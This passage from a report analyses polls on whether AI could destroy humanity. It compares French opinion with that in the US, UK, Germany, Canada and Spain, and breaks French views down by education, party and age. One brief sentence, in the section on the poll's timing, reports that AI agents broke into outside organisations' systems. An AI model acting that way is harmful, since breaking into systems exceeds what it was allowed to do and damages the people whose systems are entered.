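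"Moderate" is a weak answer, but leaving it out doesn't move the French down the order. Counting only "almost certain" and "significant", the French share is 35.7 per cent and the American 37 per cent, again too close to separate. The press accounts don't give this total for the other four countries, but their average can be estimated. Their shares for "at least moderate" range from 55 to 65 per cent and average about 60. If the six-country figure for "moderate" is a simple average, about 25.5 per cent of people in those four countries chose it. That leaves between 34 and 36 per cent for the top two answers, much the same as in France.

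A real difference appears at the top of the scale, where 17 per cent of Americans and 12.2 per cent of the French said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Translation doesn't obviously explain the gap, since "almost certainly" is easier to put into French than "significant". The American figure is the unusual one, as the other four countries average about 11 per cent by the same arithmetic, slightly less than France. Americans may be more alarmed than people in the other five countries, or more willing to choose the end of a scale.

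It is less clear how many of the French dismiss the danger. Only 6.3 per cent said there was no risk, but the share who chose either "very low" or "none" must be between 22 and 33 per cent, the range across the six countries. Since 37.7 per cent of the French did not choose "moderate" or higher, at least about 5 per cent must have given no opinion. The undecided share is probably larger, because 17 to 25 per cent of the French did not choose either side on Public First's other questions. If it were 10 per cent, about 28 per cent would count as dismissive, which is in the middle of the international range.

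### Whether to pause

Public First then asked people whether development of the most advanced models should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue because of the significant benefits it could bring.

| Country | Pause | Continue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | – |
| France | 48.3% | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| United States | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| Germany | 45.1% | 30.6–39.8% | – |
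| Canada | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | – |
| Spain | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | – |

The French are between the British and the Germans, and level with the Americans. France is 2.5 points below the UK and 3.2 above Germany, but with these samples a gap has to be about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 5.7-point gap between the UK and Germany is large enough, but it is the largest of the fifteen gaps between pairs of countries, so it is weaker evidence of a real difference than its size suggests.

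Fewer people want a pause than see a risk. In France 62.3 per cent see at least a moderate danger and 48.3 per cent want a pause, so at least 14 per cent of French adults see the danger without choosing the pause. In the United States the equivalent minimum is 15 per cent. People who see a moderate risk may think it worth running, or doubt that a pause would work. The wording may also have put some people off, because choosing the pause meant accepting that AI is already good enough. Anyone who wanted better AI but feared it was arriving too quickly had no suitable answer.

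American polls that ask about speed get higher figures, since it is easier to say that something is going too fast than to ask for it to stop. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the pace was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow.

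### Falling behind, and whether the warnings are sincere

The French differ most from the British and the Canadians on international competition. Public First asked respondents whether it would be acceptable for their country to fall behind others in AI if that meant developing it more responsibly and safely, or whether it should refuse to fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. It also asked whether employees of AI laboratories who say that AI could kill everyone really believe it or say it to promote their products.

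| Country | Accept falling behind | Refuse | Warnings sincere | Warnings are marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 42.6% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 25.4% |
| UK | 53% | – | more than "marketing" | – |
| Canada | 53% | – | more than "marketing" | – |
| United States | – | nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters | more than "marketing" | – |
| Germany | – | – | more than "marketing" | – |
| Spain | – | – | more than "marketing" | – |

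The British and the Canadians are about 10 points more willing than the French to fall behind, and chance would usually produce a gap of no more than 4. Within France, opinion is evenly divided. The 42.6 and 40.2 per cent come from the same people, so their errors are linked: a sample that happens to contain too many people who accept falling behind will tend to contain too few who refuse. The standard error of the difference between two answers to one question is therefore

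SE = √[ (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. Here the sum of the shares is 0.828, the square of their difference is 0.0006, and dividing by 2,094 gives 0.000395. The square root is 0.0199, or 2 points. Chance would therefore usually produce a gap of up to 3.9 points between these two answers in a simple random sample, and about 5 in a weighted one. The actual gap is 2.4, so the poll can't show which side is larger.

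One can only guess why the French are more reluctant. Politico regards the French company Mistral as Europe's most serious contender in advanced models, and French respondents who read about falling behind may have thought of losing it. French politicians also tend to discuss AI as a matter of sovereignty, including in the 2027 presidential campaign. But the British also have a large AI industry, and they accept falling behind more readily. The press coverage gives no German or Spanish result for this question, so we can't tell whether Germany and Spain share the French reluctance.

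The reluctance also has little to do with disbelief. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity may still want France to build it, reasoning that if the danger is coming anyway, it is better to have some control over it. Mensch's argument that the real danger is dependence on a few American companies would appeal equally to that person and to someone who thinks extinction is science fiction, so the question on falling behind cannot distinguish between them.

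Mensch, NVO and Semafor's columnist all describe suspicion of the industry's motives, and the sincerity question is Public First's closest measure of it. The suspicion has limited support in France, where nearly half of respondents thought the laboratory employees were sincere, a quarter saw marketing and another quarter chose neither. The 23.8-point gap between the sincerity and marketing answers is several times larger than chance could produce. Respondents in all six countries leaned towards sincerity, but the suspicion has plenty of supporters outside France too. Max Junestrand, who runs the American-Swedish company Legora, told Politico that much of the talk about that summer's AI hacking incidents was marketing meant to exaggerate what the systems could do.

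This result is limited because people who think an employee is sincere may also think the employee is wrong. The question also concerned staff, whereas Mensch and NVO mostly accuse companies and their heads. A French respondent could easily believe both that a worried researcher is sincere and that the employer finds the publicity useful.

### Men and women, age groups and parties in France

Loupia gives several results for groups within the French sample.

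| Group | Answer | Share of group | All French adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Refuse to fall behind | 50.3% | 40.2% |
| Women | Refuse to fall behind | 31% | 40.2% |
| Aged 18–24 | Want a pause | 55.3% | 48.3% |
| Aged 25–34 | See the warnings as marketing | 34.2% | 25.4% |
| Nouveau Front populaire voters | Want a pause | 55.8% | 48.3% |
| Ensemble voters | Want a pause | 50.6% | 48.3% |
| Rassemblement national voters | Want a pause | 48.4% | 48.3% |

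The largest difference, 19 points, is between men and women. With about 1,000 of each in the sample, chance would usually produce a gap of about 5 points. French men refuse to fall behind about as often as Trump's voters do in the United States. French reluctance to fall behind therefore comes largely from men, though there is no reason to think this pattern is peculiar to France. Social Europe reports that men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of one survey.

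The results by age are less certain. People under 25 make up roughly a tenth of French adults, so the sample probably includes a little over 200 of them. They were about 8 points more likely than older people to want a pause, but with so few respondents, chance could produce a gap as large as 9 points. Their answer is consistent with the AP-NORC poll, in which Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 25–34 group's suspicion of marketing, because that group is somewhat larger and its answer is further from the average. But with several age groups to compare, this one may still have stood out by chance.

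Support for a pause varies little by party in France. Loupia groups people by how they intend to vote. The Nouveau Front populaire is the left-wing alliance formed for the 2024 parliamentary elections, Ensemble is President Macron's centrist coalition, and the Rassemblement national is Marine Le Pen's far-right party. The left and the far right are 7.4 points apart, but a gap of nearly 9 points could arise by chance even if the sample contained 400 supporters of each. In the United States, The Blaze reports that 58 per cent of people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 44 per cent of those who voted for Trump wanted a pause, a gap of 14 points.

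More than half of Ensemble's voters favour a pause, although Macron's government hosted the Paris summit that played down existential risk. This suggests that the French public doesn't take its view of AI from its leaders, since Ensemble's voters would be the most likely to do so.

All three groups of voters are above the national average of 48.3 per cent, though Rassemblement national voters are above it by only a tenth of a point. People who support other parties, have not decided or don't plan to vote must therefore, taken together, be below it. In the United States, the undecided share explains a similar pattern. There, 22 per cent of all respondents had no opinion on the pause, compared with 16 per cent of Trump voters and 13 per cent of Harris voters, so Americans who voted for neither must have been undecided much more often. The same may be true in France, in which case the French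 who do not want a pause include many who have not thought about it.

### Three objections to the poll

#### The answer scale

Some of the 62.3 per cent may have no firm view, because Public First's question named the danger and offered a middle option. Common Dreams presented such answers as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although 26 of those 63 points are people who chose "moderate".

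The pull of the middle answer is a good reason not to say that six in ten French people fear extinction. It matters much less when comparing countries, because everyone saw the same scale. It would distort the comparison only if people in some countries were more drawn to the middle answer than people in others, and there is no sign of that. In France 26.6 per cent chose "moderate", compared with 26 per cent in the United States and an average of 25.8 per cent across the six countries.

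#### The timing

Public First began interviewing on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Coxon had resigned five days before the interviews started, and AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems over the summer. These events probably raised the figures. Digi24 reports that Politico wrote of a panic that had spread from Silicon Valley to other Western countries, but a single poll cannot show a spread without an earlier round that asked the same question.

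The available evidence suggests that the news added to an existing worry. In June 2026, according to GZERO Media (2026), Public First asked more than 18,000 people in fifteen countries, including France, Germany, the UK and the United States, about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, more than included immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. That figure measures worry in general and averages very different countries. Jain reported that 27 per cent of American voters thought extinction likely in a poll that ended on 3 June. In September, Public First found that 37 per cent of American adults chose one of its top two answers. The news may explain part of the 10-point difference, but "significant risk" is also a weaker phrase than "likely", and the two polls cannot separate these effects.

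American unease lasted into October, with the AP-NORC result published on the 8th. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) counted five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The wording differed in each poll, so the range is weak evidence of change over time.

The comparison depends on whether the news affected the French more than the others. Europeans heard Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, support the calls for a slowdown in her annual speech that week, while Americans heard Trump's "hoax" remark. If Trump's remark lowered the American figure, the normal gap between the United States and France would be a little wider than 0.7 points. But the effect cannot have been large among his own supporters, since 61 per cent of his 2024 voters still saw at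 least a moderate risk, compared with 72 per cent of Harris voters.

#### Chilson and the "tech panic"

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the American Abundance Institute, told Politico that the poll fitted the classic pattern of panic about a technology, with few present harms and many fears about the future. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. He said people had heard frightening stories about AI without experiencing its benefits, and that their experience would eventually catch up with their fear.

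In France 22 per cent of respondents never use AI and another 14.2 per cent use it less than a few times a month. Even if all of these 36.2 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, the remaining 26.1 points of the French total would have to come from the 63.8 per cent who use AI more often. At least four in ten of these regular users therefore see the risk too. The true share is almost certainly higher, since people who rarely or never use AI are very unlikely to be unanimous.

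Comparing countries gives mixed support to Chilson's idea that experience with AI reduces worry about it. Spain has the fewest people who rarely use AI and is among the least worried. But Germany is also among the least worried, even though it meets his threshold of one-third infrequent users. In France, the youngest adults are the most difficult case for him. Only 4.8 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet they want a pause more than any other age group. They may want it for reasons other than extinction, such as their job prospects, and young people differ from older ones in more than their use of chatbots. However, in American figures from April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned about the end of humanity than people who never used them.

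## What polls inside France show

French polling companies carried out at least seven national surveys on AI between 2018 and 2025, but none of the published summaries gives a result for a question about extinction. The companies asked about jobs, schools, false information, personal data and AI in general, so the published results don't show whether the French fear or dismiss extinction from AI. They do show which French people worry about AI, and the surveys began well before the warnings of 2023.

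### The surveys in date order

The earliest poll is Ifop's *Notoriété et image de l'Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2018), for Impact AI, an association that promotes responsible uses of the technology. It found that 73 per cent of adults had a good image of AI and 63 per cent trusted it. Ifop asked the other 37 per cent to choose their main reason for distrust from a list. Job losses came first with 32 per cent, then risks to privacy and data with 28 per cent. Another 18 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all adults, chose the fear that AI would overtake human intelligence. This answer does not measure fear of extinction, since AI could overtake people without destroying them.

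Ifop also asked respondents who had heard of AI what they knew about it, without suggesting answers. Only 4 per cent mentioned that it could eventually replace human beings, and 1 per cent that it was dangerous or frightening. The poll took place four years before ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of opinion today.

Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a survey for the news magazine *Le Point*, comes closest to the subject. In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, Cluster17 asked whether AI and text generators such as ChatGPT were "un progrès pour l'humanité" (progress for humanity), "un danger pour l'humanité" (a danger to humanity), both or neither. Of the respondents, 8 per cent chose progress, 28 per cent danger, 51 per cent both and 6 per cent neither, and 7 per cent did not know.

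Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023), for the consulting firm Talan, followed two weeks later. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents said they had fears about the emergence of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Ifop did not ask what they were afraid of, but it asked whether people agreed with statements about data security, copyright, false information, schools and work.

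In June 2023 *Le Point* commissioned another survey, Cluster17's *Rapport des Français à robotisation et à l'IA* (2023), which covered only jobs, robots and surgery by robots. Of people in work, 49 per cent thought a system like ChatGPT could do at least part of their job, and 38 per cent of those felt threatened by this. The same month, Lévy, Reich and Ollivier (2023), in *L'intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail*, reported a Toluna Harris poll in which 51 per cent of respondents saw AI as a danger to the world of work and 37 per cent as an opportunity. On ethics, 85 per cent were worried by the spread of fake news and 84 per cent by invasions of privacy.

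*Le Point* published another poll on AI days before the Paris summit, Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), in which 49 per cent called AI progress, 25 per cent a threat and 26 per cent neither. In March 2025, the third wave of the Talan survey, Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2025), found that 76 per cent had fears, down from 79 per cent a year earlier. The rise since 2023 is too large to be due to chance, but the small fall after 2024 could be.

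In Elabe's June 2026 survey, 65 per cent of respondents used AI, 54 per cent saw it as a threat and 46 per cent wanted strong regulation even if it slowed innovation. The 54 per cent is about twice the share who chose "threat" in a February 2025 poll, but a different pollster ran that poll and asked different questions, so the comparison is not evidence that worry doubled.

CeSIA's OpinionWay poll asked about the pace of AI, and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In April 2023, 8 per cent said AI was progress for humanity, but that was a different question, and the match is a coincidence.

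The table gives the item in each survey that comes closest to an extinction question.

| Interviews | Pollster and client | Sample | Closest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 October 2018 | Ifop for Impact AI | 1,004 adults, plus 501 employees | "La crainte que l'Intelligence Artificielle ne dépasse l'intelligence humaine" (the fear that AI will overtake human intelligence) |
| 15–16 April 2023 | Cluster17 for *Le Point* | 2,242 adults | "un danger pour l'humanité" (a danger to humanity) |
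| 2–3 May 2023 | Ifop for Talan | 1,008 adults | "avez-vous des craintes" (do you have fears) about generative AI |
| 10–11 June 2023 (May, according to the method page) | Cluster17 for *Le Point* | 1,563 adults | "une menace sur votre avenir professionnel" (a threat to your future at work) |
| 16–19 June 2023 | Lévy and colleagues, Toluna Harris | 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 | "plutôt un danger" (more of a danger) for the world of work |
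| 4–7 February 2025 | Cluster17 for *Le Point* | 1,543 adults | "une menace" (a threat), with no object |
| 18–19 March 2025 | Ifop for Talan | 1,100 adults | the same as in May 2023 |

### What "a danger to humanity" measured

In April 2023, 8 per cent of the French called AI progress, 28 per cent called it a danger to humanity and 51 per cent answered "both". So 59 per cent saw it at least partly as progress, and 79 per cent at least partly as a danger. Neither the 28 nor the 79 per cent can validly be compared with the 46 per cent of Americans who told YouGov that month that they were concerned about extinction, because the questions differ. The French would look calmer than the Americans on the first figure and more worried on the second.

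The French phrase "a danger to humanity" is also vague. It appeared on the list as the opposite of "progress for humanity", a stock expression for any welcome invention. A respondent who thought AI would ruin schools and put people out of work could reasonably choose it without thinking of extinction. The 79 per cent therefore measures how many people thought AI could seriously harm society, and an unknown share of them had extinction in mind.

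The 2023 and 2025 surveys for *Le Point* cannot show a trend. The share choosing "progress" rose from 8 to 49 per cent, but in 2025 Cluster17 dropped the words "for humanity" and the answer "both", which half of respondents had chosen in 2023. People with mixed feelings had to choose one side or say "neither". Answers about particular fields were still mixed. In medicine, 76 per cent saw AI as an opportunity and 7 per cent as a threat, while in news and information 16 per cent saw an opportunity and 60 per cent a threat.

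### Are the educated and well-off less worried?

Most French commentators who dismiss AI catastrophe in print are graduates in well-paid jobs. If graduates were much less worried than other people, these commentators could be mistaking the view of their own circle for that of the country. Cluster17 interpreted its April 2023 results similarly, as another sign of a split between an optimistic elite and a more pessimistic working class.

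The table shows its results by education, as percentages of each group. The baccalauréat is the exam at the end of secondary school, and five years of study after it correspond to a master's degree. The last column comes from the February 2025 survey.

| Education | Danger | Both | Danger at least in part | Progress or neither | Don't know | Threat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the baccalauréat | 41 | 35 | 76 | 13 | 11 | 37 |
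| Baccalauréat | 30 | 51 | 81 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| One or two years after it | 33 | 49 | 82 | 13 | 5 | 25 |
| Three or four years | 18 | 62 | 80 | 17 | 4 | 19 |
| Five years or more | 11 | 63 | 74 | 23 | 3 | 15 |
| All adults | 28 | 51 | 79 | 14 | 7 | 25 |

Similar shares of people without the baccalauréat and people with a master's degree saw AI as a danger at least in part, at 76 and 74 per cent. The split between them appears in the first column, where those without the baccalauréat were almost four times as likely to call AI simply a danger. Most of those with a master's degree answered "both", meaning they saw benefits as well as danger, and only 15 per cent called AI simply progress.

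The most educated respondents seldom answered "don't know", and 23 per cent of them saw no danger, compared with 13 per cent of those without the baccalauréat. Some difference remains among people who gave an opinion, with 76 per cent of the most educated and 85 per cent of those without the baccalauréat seeing a danger. This 9-point gap is probably real but not large, since chance would usually produce a gap of no more than 7 points if each group had about 400 respondents.

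The results by income and occupation are similar. In households with more than 5,000 euros a month, 14 per cent chose "danger", compared with 36 per cent in those with 1,000 to 1,500 euros. Including people who chose "both", the totals were 75 and 77 per cent respectively. Managers and senior professionals were again more likely to see no danger (23 per cent) than clerical and service employees (12 per cent) or manual workers (15 per cent).

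The surveys for Talan suggest the opposite. In the table, "never heard" is the percentage of respondents who had never heard of generative AI before the interview, and "fears" is the percentage who had some or many fears about it.

| Education | Never heard, 2023 | Fears, 2023 | Never heard, 2025 | Fears, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diploma or a basic school certificate | 43 | 57 | 24 | 77 |
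| Vocational certificate | 39 | 66 | 18 | 75 |
| Baccalauréat | 25 | 71 | 12 | 70 |
| First years of university | 19 | 76 | 6 | 78 |
| Higher degree | 10 | 77 | 3 | 81 |
| All adults | 29 | 68 | 14 | 76 |

In 2023, people with a higher degree were 20 percentage points more likely to have fears about AI than people with no diploma. Even with only 200 respondents in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 12 points. By 2025, fear had risen by 20 points among people with no diploma, which shrank the gap to 4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the same two years, the share of people with no diploma who had never heard of generative AI fell by 19 points. The two changes may have separate causes, but many people with no diploma probably seemed unafraid in 2023 because they did not yet know what the question was about.

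Graduates also worry about more specific risks. In 2025 Ifop found that 80 per cent of people with a higher degree saw generative AI as a serious risk to data security, and the same share thought it raised major problems for copyright. Among people with no diploma, the figures were 59 and 46 per cent. Yet 54 per cent of graduates would recommend generative AI to friends and family, compared with 23 per cent of people with no diploma.

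Managers and senior professionals in France see their jobs as more exposed to AI than clerical and service employees do, but feel less threatened. In a June 2023 Cluster17 poll, 62 per cent of managers and senior professionals thought a tool like ChatGPT could do part of their work, and 26 per cent of those felt threatened, or 16 per cent of the whole group. Among clerical and service employees, 53 per cent thought so and 45 per cent of those felt threatened, or 24 per cent of the whole group. Only about 9 per cent of manual workers felt threatened, mainly because three-quarters of them thought a chatbot could not do any of their work.

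Highly educated French people are less hostile to AI than others, mainly because they see more benefits in it. They are also somewhat more likely to see no danger in it, though only a minority do. These surveys cannot show whether the highly educated are less worried about extinction, because a graduate who fears fake news and copyright theft, or a worker who thinks AI is bad, may still find the idea of extinction absurd.

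### Political families and age groups

Cluster17 redrew some of its sixteen voter groups between the two surveys, so the table includes only groups whose names stayed the same. The figures are percentages of each group.

| Group | Profile | Danger, 2023 | Danger at least in part, 2023 | Threat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Réfractaires | Working-class, hostile to elites, immigration and the EU | 58 | 81 | 48 |
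| Sociaux-patriotes | Hostile to immigration, in favour of public services | 47 | 86 | 48 |
| Révoltés | Mostly young and working-class, hostile to elites, in favour of redistribution | 33 | 73 | 52 |
| Multiculturalistes | Young graduates, strongly progressive and green | 11 | 78 | 26 |
| Libéraux | Well-off graduates who favour free markets | 15 | 69 | 14 |
| Sociaux-démocrates | Moderate left, pro-European | 6 | 73 | 15 |
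| Centristes | Well-off graduates, strongly pro-European | 9 | 75 | 6 |

In the 2025 column, worry is highest among groups on both the left and the right who feel that those in power ignore people like them, and lowest in the prosperous centre. Voters in the 2024 European elections show a similar pattern. Among those who backed the radical-left party La France insoumise, 35 per cent saw AI as a threat, as did 30 per cent of Rassemblement national voters, compared with 15 per cent of Socialist voters and 10 per cent of voters for Macron's party, Renaissance. Each of the sixteen groups is small, though. The Révoltés make up 4 per cent of the population, or about 60 respondents in 2025, so their figure of 52 per cent could be off by 12 points or more.

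As with education, the groups differ much less when "both" counts as seeing a danger. Counted that way, the share in 2023 ranged from 69 to 86 per cent across all sixteen groups, while the share who chose "danger" alone ranged from 6 to 58 per cent. The wide range in the "danger" share seems to come from how people feel about AI overall, which may depend on how much they trust the people who build and promote it. That would also explain why the groups most hostile to elites judge AI most harshly.

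Political differences almost disappear in the Talan survey. In March 2025, 74 per cent of Macron's first-round voters in the 2022 presidential election had fears about generative AI, as did 74 per cent of Marine Le Pen's. Supporters of the conservative party Les Républicains were more fearful (87 per cent), though Ifop probably surveyed fewer than 100 of them.

In February 2025, 70 per cent of Renaissance voters said AI was progress. This is compatible with the support for a pause that Public First found in Macron's coalition, since someone can think AI is progress and still want its most powerful versions delayed.

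In the Talan survey, fears varied more with age than with politics. In 2025, 87 per cent of people aged 65 or over had fears, compared with 62 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. Among those who had heard of generative AI, 19 per cent of the older group used it, against 63 per cent of the younger. Across all ages, 67 per cent of users had fears, compared with 81 per cent of people who knew of the tools but never used them. That fits Neil Chilson's argument that experience calms people, although people who are afraid of a technology are also less likely to try it. In the April 2023 survey for *Le Point*, by contrast, the share who at least partly saw AI as a danger to humanity varied little with age, from 74 to 83 per cent.

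### Low worry, low knowledge and rejection

A French person who doesn't report fear of AI may know little about it, may know about it and be unworried, or may have considered the idea of catastrophe and rejected it. Only the last of these dismisses the risk in the sense that commentators mean. These surveys measure knowledge and worry fairly well, but they hardly measure rejection.

Much of the apparent calm in 2023 came from people who had never heard of generative AI. In May of that year, 7 per cent of adults had no fears at all. The share was 17 per cent among those who had never heard of generative AI before the interview and 2 per cent among those who had. Since 29 per cent of the sample had never heard of it, they made up roughly three-quarters of the people without any fear. They were also less likely to have a view on specific risks. For example, 58 per cent did not know whether generative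 AI threatened data security, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else.

This explanation had weakened by 2025, when Ifop found that only 29 per cent of the people without any fear had never heard of generative AI. People also know more about the subject in general. The share who told Cluster17 that they knew what AI and text generators were rose from 67 per cent in April 2023 to 79 per cent in February 2025. (The company's 2025 slides put the increase at 2 points, which does not match its own earlier report.)

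French people who are unworried about AI fall into two groups. In March 2025, 19 per cent of the French said they had no particular fears, and 5 per cent said they had none at all. Of those with no particular fears, 73 per cent thought generative AI was a new industrial revolution and 68 per cent would recommend it to people close to them. Of those with no fears at all, only 30 per cent saw an industrial revolution, 22 per cent thought AI would transform jobs and 24 per cent would recommend it. This second group was only about 55 people, so each of its figures could be off by 10 points or more, but the differences between the groups are much larger than that. Most people in the second group seem to think that AI doesn't matter much, or not to think about it.

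Ifop found a similar indifference in 2018, when 16 per cent of respondents said they took no interest at all in debates about AI. Another 17 per cent said they opposed its development. Both groups might have said no if asked whether they worried about extinction, but those with no interest in the debate would not have been rejecting one side of it.

In April 2023, 14 per cent of the French, and 23 per cent of the most highly educated, called AI either progress or neither progress nor a danger. This is the closest figure in these surveys for how many people reject the idea that AI could destroy humanity. But these respondents did not say that it could never happen, and someone who believes there is a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe might also decline to call AI a danger. In Public First's poll, which asked about destruction, 6.3 per cent of the French said there was no risk.

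A French pollster could separate the possible answers by asking three questions in order. The first would be whether respondents had heard that some scientists believe AI could end humanity. The second would be whether they thought this was possible, which YouGov asked in the United States. Only those who thought it possible would then be asked how worried they were. Respondents who had heard the warning but called it impossible would count as dismissing it, and the pollster could compare their share among graduates and non-graduates.

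## General feeling about AI in France and other countries

Six international surveys compare how nervous or excited people in France and other countries are about AI, and whether they expect it to do more good than harm. People can be nervous or pessimistic about AI without believing it could cause human extinction.

The six surveys seem to conflict on how the French feel about AI. In three, the French, or Western Europeans as a group, are less worried than the Americans and the British. In the other three, the French are among the most worried.

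### The Ipsos AI Monitor

The Ipsos AI Monitor is an online survey, begun at the end of 2021, that asks people whether they agree with short statements about AI. For the 2025 wave, Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults under 75 in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April, an average of about 770 per country. With samples of that size, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points between two countries.

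The table shows the percentage of each country's respondents who agreed.

| Statement | France | Germany | Italy | Spain | Great Britain | United States | 30-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me nervous | 50 | 46 | 44 | 51 | 61 | 64 | 53 |
| They make me excited | 40 | 45 | 49 | 45 | 37 | 38 | 52 |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 41 | 49 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 42 | 56 |
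| I trust my government to regulate AI responsibly | 42 | 49 | 50 | 55 | 39 | 31 | 54 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 31 | 41 | 54 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 48 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 38 | 47 | 57 | 52 | 38 | 37 | 54 |

The average across countries is a poor benchmark for France. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) explains that the average is not adjusted for population, so Indonesia, where 80 per cent were excited about AI in 2025, counts as much as the United States. The report also warns that online samples in some countries, such as Brazil and India, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It does not list France, Germany, Britain or the United States among them, so these four are easier to compare with one another.

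The French were 11 points less likely than the British, and 14 points less likely than the Americans, to say that AI made them nervous. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. A larger undecided share in France does not explain them either, since 42 per cent of the French said that AI did not make them nervous, compared with 28 per cent of Americans and 29 per cent of Britons. The 4-point gap between France and Germany could be due to chance.

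The French were hardly more enthusiastic than the British or the Americans, however. The three countries were within 3 points of one another on excitement and within 2 on benefits. Among the thirty countries surveyed, only Canadians were less likely than the French to see more benefits than drawbacks, and Belgians were as likely as the French. The typical French respondent expected little from AI but was not especially nervous about it.

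Nervousness about AI is also a poor predictor of answers on extinction. In the spring 2025 Ipsos survey, Americans were 14 points more likely than the French to be nervous, but when Public First asked in September 2026 whether AI could destroy humanity, the two countries differed by less than a point. The Spanish were as nervous as the French but clearly less likely to see a risk of destruction. The surveys were 17 months apart, so feelings may have changed.

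Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) gives British results from the next wave, which covered 32 countries. In Britain 62 per cent were nervous and 29 per cent excited, against averages of 50 and 51 per cent. Nervousness had barely changed since 2025, but excitement had fallen by 8 points, more than chance would usually produce. Ipsos suggests that AI may have disappointed people. Only 35 per cent of Britons said it had profoundly changed their daily lives, against an average of 54 per cent. In Britain, 56 per cent expected it to make the job market worse. Britons can therefore be both nervous about AI and unimpressed by it, so low excitement is a poor measure of how much danger people see.

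### Change since the end of 2021

The share of people in France who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 10 points between the 2022 and 2025 editions of the Monitor, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The share rose by 12 points in Germany and 5 in Britain.

For the first wave, where that rise began, the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) gives 31 per cent for France, 32 per cent for Canada and 35 per cent for the United States. The table's late-2021 figures for Germany and Britain are the 2025 results minus the changes Stanford reports.

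| Country | Benefits, late 2021 | Benefits, 2023 | Benefits, 2024 | Benefits, 2025 | Nervous, 2023 | Nervous, 2024 | Nervous, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 31 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 52 | 49 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Great Britain | 38 | 46 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 64 | 61 |
| United States | 35 | 37 | 39 | 42 | 63 | 64 | 64 |

French opinion improved until 2024 and then stopped improving. The French had risen 10 points but were only level with the Americans, who had risen 7. The British share peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had fallen back to 38 per cent in 2026, about where it began.

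Nervousness about AI rose by an average of 12 points between December 2021 and the 2023 wave in the 24 countries that took part both times, according to Ipsos' *Global Views on AI 2023* (2023). ChatGPT came out between those two waves. After 2023, nervousness changed by no more than 4 points in any of the four countries in the table, which could be due to chance. The French therefore came to see more benefits in AI without becoming noticeably less nervous, so the two answers need separate explanations.

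### Trust in government

Ipsos suggests that distrust of government may explain some of the nervousness in the United States, where only 31 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the survey. The four main countries fit this explanation, as Germans trusted their government most and were the least nervous, followed in order by the French, the British and the Americans.

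Trust in government and nervousness about AI show little relation across Ipsos's thirty countries. Trust was almost as low in Japan (32 per cent) as in the United States, but the Japanese were the least nervous, at 29 per cent. The Irish and the Germans trusted their governments equally (49 per cent), but 64 per cent of the Irish were nervous, compared with 46 per cent of the Germans. The correlation between trust and nervousness is 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Without Japan it is −0.15.

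Trust could still matter within a country if the people who distrust the government are also the ones nervous about AI, but national averages cannot show whether they are. In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey, people's trust in the European Union, the United States or China to regulate AI generally matched their overall opinion of that power. French respondents' answers about their own government may likewise reflect their general opinion of it in spring 2025 more than their view of its AI policy.

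### English-speaking countries and the continent

Two other surveys support the division in Ipsos's figures on nervousness. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In each country, 33 to 40 per cent of people had neither a positive nor a negative view of AI. Among the rest, Western Europeans leaned slightly towards positive views and people in the English-speaking countries towards negative ones.

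Mandate, a polling company, surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries in 2026. According to Social Europe, 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 per cent across the other seven countries. Among progressive voters in the United States and Britain, as many as 57 per cent saw AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers prevailed among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

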